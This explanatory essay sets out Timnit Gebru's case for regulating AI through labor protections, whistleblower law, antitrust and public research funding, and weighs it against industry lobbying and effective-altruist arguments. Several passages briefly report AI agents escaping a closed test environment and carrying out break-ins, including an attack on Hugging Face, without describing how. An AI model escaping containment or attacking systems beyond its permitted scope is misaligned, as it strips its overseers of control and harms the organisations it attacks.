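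Three Facebook moderators in Germany made a podcast despite strict nondisclosure agreements. They used false names, and the producers distorted their voices. They recorded in German because their accents in English might have given them away. Miceli later read their demands aloud at a European Parliament hearing, where a Venezuelan participant, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, also testified. Another participant, Botlhokwa Ranta, found that migrant women whom Sama had dismissed were stranded in Nairobi, and the project helped 11 of them get home.

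In a comment published by the Data Workers' Inquiry, Gebru values the project as a way of "supporting workers in telling their own stories". It has found things that outsiders would have struggled to find. But it cannot show how common they are, because it recruited only people already involved in organizing workers, which excluded labelers who were satisfied with their jobs.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include several DAIR researchers, surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries. It found that 55% had severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress, and that average distress was higher than in earlier surveys of moderators elsewhere. In interviews, moderators blamed both the images and their working conditions, including low pay, expired work permits and useless wellness programs. Severe or moderate-to-severe distress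 affected 78% of Meta moderators and 47% of TikTok moderators, but that gap is hard to interpret. All the Meta moderators surveyed had left the job, because the researchers avoided recruiting current ones for fear of exposing them, and former moderators were more distressed in general. The sample also came from online groups of moderators, where people with grievances may be more likely to answer.

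Low pay extends beyond Sama and beyond moderators. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* reports that data labelers in Kenya earned around $200 from their main employer or platform in the month before its survey. Two in ten of the men and none of the women reached WageIndicator's estimate of what they needed to live on. In a US survey by the union CWA, only 23% of data workers had health insurance from their employer.

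Two more rules follow from the inquiry and the surveys. Confidentiality agreements should not stop workers from describing their own pay and conditions, since otherwise even those willing to testify have to disguise their voices. The company should also pay for workers' treatment after their contracts end, since the distress seems to persist.

### Why she starts with labor and antitrust

In a December 2021 Guardian op-ed, Gebru wrote that when people ask her which regulations would protect them from AI, she always starts with "labor protections and antitrust measures". She had noticed that this answer disappoints people who expect rules about the technology. She called such rules important too, but thinks the first priority is to reduce companies' power and give more of it to people who speak up against them.

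Her example came from the war in Ethiopia. In October 2021 she and others reported a post in Amharic that called for genocide, and Facebook answered that it broke no rules. The company removed it only after journalists asked why. Facebook already had a rule against such posts, so another rule would have changed nothing. Someone needed the power to make the company apply the one it had. She thought employees could sometimes do this, and cited Frances Haugen, who had just given Congress internal documents about Facebook's harms. Antitrust helps because an employee who quarrels with one of a few giant companies has few other places to work. The op-ed also proposed publicly funded research, another way to reduce dependence on those companies.

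The ranking depends on employees using greater power to restrain their employer, but sometimes they do the reverse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of them owned shares that were about to become very valuable. Antitrust could also add to the pressure to release products before they are safe, by increasing the number of competitors. Both points are reasons not to leave rules on the technology until later, though neither defeats Gebru's case for protecting dissenters.

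### From workplace abuse to unsafe products

The op-ed praised a new California law, the Silenced No More Act, and said it should apply everywhere. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of racial discrimination after leaving the company, helped write it. Companies often make workers sign agreements not to talk about what happened to them, either when they join or in return for money when they leave. An earlier California law limited such agreements in cases of sexual harassment, and the new one extended those limits to other kinds of harassment and discrimination, including by race. It also bars employers from using severance agreements to stop people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace.

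But a product can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law in the workplace. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The Silenced No More Act would not have protected an employee who said the company was neglecting safety. OpenAI dropped the policy after the report. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

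Legislators have since closed part of this gap.

| | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Silenced No More Act (California, in force 2022) | Employees and former employees bound by an agreement | Harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts in the workplace |
| SB 53 (California, in force 2026) | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to manage serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
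| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, introduced 2025) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Security flaws, breaches of law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| EU whistleblower directive (covers the AI Act from August 2026) | Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act |

SB 53 is the clearest advance, because the danger an employee reports doesn't have to be illegal, and the largest developers must set up an anonymous channel for such reports. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An engineer who finds that a hiring tool rejects Black applicants has to rely on older laws. In effect, SB 53 protects employees who watch for the disasters that effective altruists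 worry about most. It also excludes contractors, and so most data workers, which leaves out many of the workers Gebru writes about. The federal bill would fit her position better because it includes contractors and has no such threshold for harm.

### What insiders can't see

Even a perfect whistleblower law helps only if someone inside the company knows about the harm. Gebru's own career shows that insiders can miss it, since it took a student, Buolamwini, to notice the bias that Gender Shades measured. Anthropic, too, at first missed three of its models' break-ins in 2026. Data workers see even less, because their employers split the work into small pieces and often don't tell them what it is for. Whistleblowers therefore can't replace outside testing, which Gebru and her co-signatories asked for in the 2023 EU brief.

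Disclosure also changes little unless somebody acts on it, though publicity did lead Sama to fix some of its problems. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on their treatment of workers, at first gave the company no points. After Sama changed 24 policies and practices, its score rose to 5 out of 10 in 2023. Fairwork (2025) found further improvements, but still saw gaps in living wages and in workers' collective representation. Closing those gaps would require Sama to spend the most money or give up the most control.

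The op-ed anticipated this objection by demanding much stronger penalties for companies that break existing labor law. In the United States, an employer that illegally fires someone for organizing usually has to offer the worker the job back and pay lost wages, but the main federal labor law imposes no fine.

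## Why does she oppose rules shaped by AI companies and effective altruists?

Legislators would have to write those stronger penalties, and Gebru does not trust many of the people advising them. She argues that companies won't restrain themselves when it would reduce their profits. She also says that talk of extinction shifts blame from the people who build AI to the machines, and that the same wealthy people fund the companies, the research and the policy advice. These objections don't depend on one another, and some have better evidence than others.

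### Profit and self-restraint

In her 2023 Guardian interview, Gebru said companies would not regulate themselves without "external pressure". Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, quotes her as wanting "something better than just a profit motive". The reasoning is economic. A company that spends more than its rivals on safety or labelers' wages has higher costs and slower releases, so its restraint tends to end when it gets expensive.

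A company can also call for regulation in public and resist it in private. The notes to *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us with Gebru, point to TIME's reporting that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, even as Altman toured the world calling for AI regulation.

Many people inside the companies now accept her premise. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter in July about automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the signatories admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally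 slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the companies to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Competitors who jointly hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" their talks. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei thought coordination would need an antitrust waiver and that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration thought the companies wanted protection from competitors.

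Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on September 18, saying that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down alone or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements". Like Gebru, he distrusts the companies, but he also fears extinction, a fear she rejects, so it is possible to hold both views.

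Gebru's suspicion of the request is reasonable. A joint slowdown would save the leading companies money and could help them keep their lead. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Amodei's essay also calls for export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. Both would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whether or not they improved safety. But regulatory capture requires a regulator who gives in, and the administration's first response to the antitrust exemption was hostile.

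Companies do sometimes hold back on their own, even though pausing puts them at a disadvantage in a race. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a closed test environment. But OpenAI did this two months after the Hugging Face break-in, while state attorneys general were demanding answers, which is the kind of external pressure Gebru had in mind.

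The White House standards of September 29 fit her argument better. The signatories Goodman lists include Musk, Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Google's Sundar Pichai. Trump used the occasion to promise that the US would keep its lead in AI. The standards are voluntary, so a company can abandon any it finds too expensive. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but that would hold companies only to what they had chosen to promise.

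Other events that year look more like regulatory capture. Democracy Now! reported that in May Trump canceled the signing of an executive order restricting AI, apparently after consulting Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. If that account is right, the people facing the restrictions helped stop them. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, had already told Congress about pressure to override state AI laws and grant developers broad immunity.

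### Builders and machines

The pause letter of March 2023 asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first footnote cited the Stochastic Parrots paper. In their reply, Gebru and her co-authors agreed with "a number of recommendations" in the letter, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The letter also called for audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Its statement that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), is close to Gebru's own position.

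She and her co-authors objected to the letter's description of AI as "powerful digital minds". Axbom, who writes about digital ethics, reproduces their argument that inflated language makes people think a sentient being is behind the text. As a result, they argued, people trust ChatGPT too readily and treat the software, instead of the company, as the one that acted. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) backed them a few days later and rejected "more self-regulation by the tech industry".

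Gebru said on Reimagining the Internet, a podcast hosted by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, that talk of extinction helps companies in two ways. It distracts legislators, who discuss a new body for existential risks instead of asking about stolen data or underpaid workers, even though agencies such as the FTC already know how to regulate corporations. It also sells the product, because people who believe a system could destroy the world will believe it can solve their problems. She mentioned a doctor who had reportedly assumed that a diagnosis from a ChatGPT-like system must be accurate.

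On Democracy Now!, the journalist Karen Hao gives a similar account. In her account, senators asked Altman about jobs, copyright and the environment, and he told them to worry about rogue AI that did not yet exist. The senators then turned from current regulation to future regulation. After Trump returned to office, Altman asked the Senate for a "light-touch approach" so the US could beat China. Hao is paraphrasing, but the change in his message supports Gebru's suspicion that he chose his warnings to suit the audience. It also suggests companies can resist regulation without mentioning extinction.

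Gebru's claim about how AI companies present themselves is harder to test. She told Duran in November 2026 that the "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and apocalypse if they don't. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up this talk because they wanted defense contracts and planned to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. If the same talk explains both a share sale and the decision to put one off, neither is evidence of the motive.

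Warnings about extinction can also cost a company money. Teachout, who shares Gebru's view of the industry's lobbying, points out in The Capitol Forum that a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, and that investors avoid products likely to bring huge liability. The warnings may also make it harder to avoid blame in court. California calls OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face foreseeable, and the state's case is stronger because OpenAI's chief executive had spent years warning about AI that escapes human control. Gebru's argument about what legislators pay attention to is stronger than her argument about liability.

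In 2023, Gebru mocked AI developers for the excuse "We don't know what it's going to do." Some safety advocates would say the developers are telling the truth. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that AI is "grown rather than written", meaning that engineers set up the training but do not write the resulting program line by line. Even if developers can't predict what their systems will do, that is a poor excuse. The law generally holds the owner of a tiger responsible for what the tiger does, precisely because nobody can predict it.

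### Who pays

Gebru objects to EA largely because of its funders' influence. In a November 2022 Wired op-ed, soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, she argued that the movement's rich backers had steered AI research toward their own fears and away from people whom AI already harms. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's biggest donors and a major investor in Anthropic. In 2026 she named Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as people who had put money into AI while warning that it could end humanity.

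AI companies and effective altruists do overlap. Tallinn, who helped create Skype, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head joined OpenAI's board. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and PC Gamer puts its 2021 gift at about $4.2 million. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he set up xAI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Musk had no part in drafting the letter and called the idea that he was trying to slow his competitors "hilarious".

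Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Few congressional offices have AI experts of their own, and no comparable program was paying data workers to advise senators, so whoever pays for the experts has a lot of influence over which dangers get attention.

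But the results don't look much like a favor to the industry. Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Gebru also wants companies to disclose more, although she would start with different information.

### Counting capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence about industry influence. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months, read news reports and earlier research, and listed 27 mechanisms of capture. These include lobbying, private meetings, hyping technology, retaliation against whistleblowers and the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs.

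The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories, which they narrowed down from 24,629 search results. The results covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories.

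There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Two people labeled each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, but another pair might have reached a different total. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. The list of mechanisms is also broad enough to include a company ignoring copyright law, which is bad behavior but doesn't show that a regulator has given in. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not measure how much capture occurs.

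The study supports Gebru's view that companies influence regulation in many ways at once. It gives less support to her emphasis on extinction arguments. The researchers found that the most common arguments used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. The articles all date from before the warnings of 2026, so extinction may feature more often now.

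### What safety advocates reply

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction have backed binding laws that big AI companies fought. The best example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, pay for outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued developers whose models caused a catastrophe. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic criticized an early draft and later said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

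Effective altruists are not simply a front for the AI industry, since they fought it over SB 1047. But the bill does support a narrower complaint of Gebru's about priorities because, like SB 53, it dealt with catastrophes. Her dispute with the bill's supporters is therefore mostly about which harms should come first.

Many of them see no need to choose between addressing current harms and future risks. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against building superintelligence, told Canadian parliamentarians that governments should deal with current harms "through existing legislation by applying liability", according to openparliament.ca. The Future of Life Institute told its critics in 2023 that it also took discrimination and the concentration of economic power seriously. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Gebru and similar critics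 should be "natural allies" and deserve as much support as possible. But it also quotes a tweet in which she dismissed "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit", so she may not want such an alliance.

Some of Gebru's allies also want attention to both present and future harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports on a 2023 statement against AI harms that Gebru signed. Another signatory, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, shared the statement along with an expert group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention.

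Safety advocates also reply that a funder's motive can't refute an argument. Whether AI could escape human control depends on what the systems can do, not on Tallinn's investments. Similarly, Gebru isn't wrong just because she has a book to sell. Not everyone giving the warning has a product to promote, either. Goudarzi (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis among those who signed that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, but also Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. Gebru is right to want a claim checked more carefully when the person making it has a motive, but pointing out the motive is not a substitute for checking the claim.

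Gebru gave reasons of her own on Reimagining the Internet, where she said she saw no scientific basis for claims that language models were developing surprising new abilities. Good exam results could come from benchmark contamination, and outsiders can't check because companies won't disclose the training data. This objection was strong in 2023 but is much weaker now that AI systems have proved previously unproved theorems, whose proofs can't have been in the training data.

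The 2026 break-ins also count against treating the danger as marketing, because no company would advertise its product by attacking Hugging Face and inviting lawsuits. In her October interview with Democracy Now!, Gebru still called the claims of existential risk overblown. The systems may well be as faulty as she says, but agents that misunderstand their limits are more dangerous if they are good at hacking. The break-ins are good evidence that developers can lose control of AI, though poor evidence that it will kill everyone.

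Although the two camps disagree, a law based on either one's argument would stop much the same projects. Gebru and Torres end their paper on TESCREAL by urging researchers to stop trying to build a system that does everything and to work on well-defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. Miotti wants to prevent superintelligence because he thinks nobody could control it.

### Public money, and who would control it

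Gebru proposes public funding as an alternative to company and EA money. In her 2021 Guardian op-ed, she called for governments to fund independent AI research institutes as a counterweight to the big companies and the elite universities that work closely with them. She told Scientific American in 2026 that research incentives must also be "decoupled" from the military, which has historically funded much of the field in the United States. She holds up as an example Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages. It set up its own computing cluster to avoid renting from Google or Amazon.

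A small budget can pay for language tools and, as Gender Shades showed, for tests of products already on sale. It can't pay for the computing power to train a rival to the biggest models, but Gebru wouldn't want one. To test a frontier model before its release, public researchers would need a legal right of access to the company as well as a grant.

Gebru has been vaguer about who would hand out the money. On Reimagining the Internet, she said people who have experienced AI's harms should be in charge, which suggests that affected communities should help choose the projects. But governments may prefer to choose for themselves. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation canceled hundreds of grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation, and a study like Gender Shades would have been an obvious target.

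Companies can influence public programs too. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot program that gives academics access to computing power, started in 2024 with contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Private philanthropy raises a similar problem. DAIR began with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, so Gebru's independence has depended on fortunes made in business and finance.

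An endowment would be safer than annual grants, because a government that disliked the findings could not easily take the money back. Its trustees would also need protection from companies. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules on dealings between government and industry to prevent conflicts of interest. The same rules could bar anyone with a stake in an AI company from awarding the endowment's grants.
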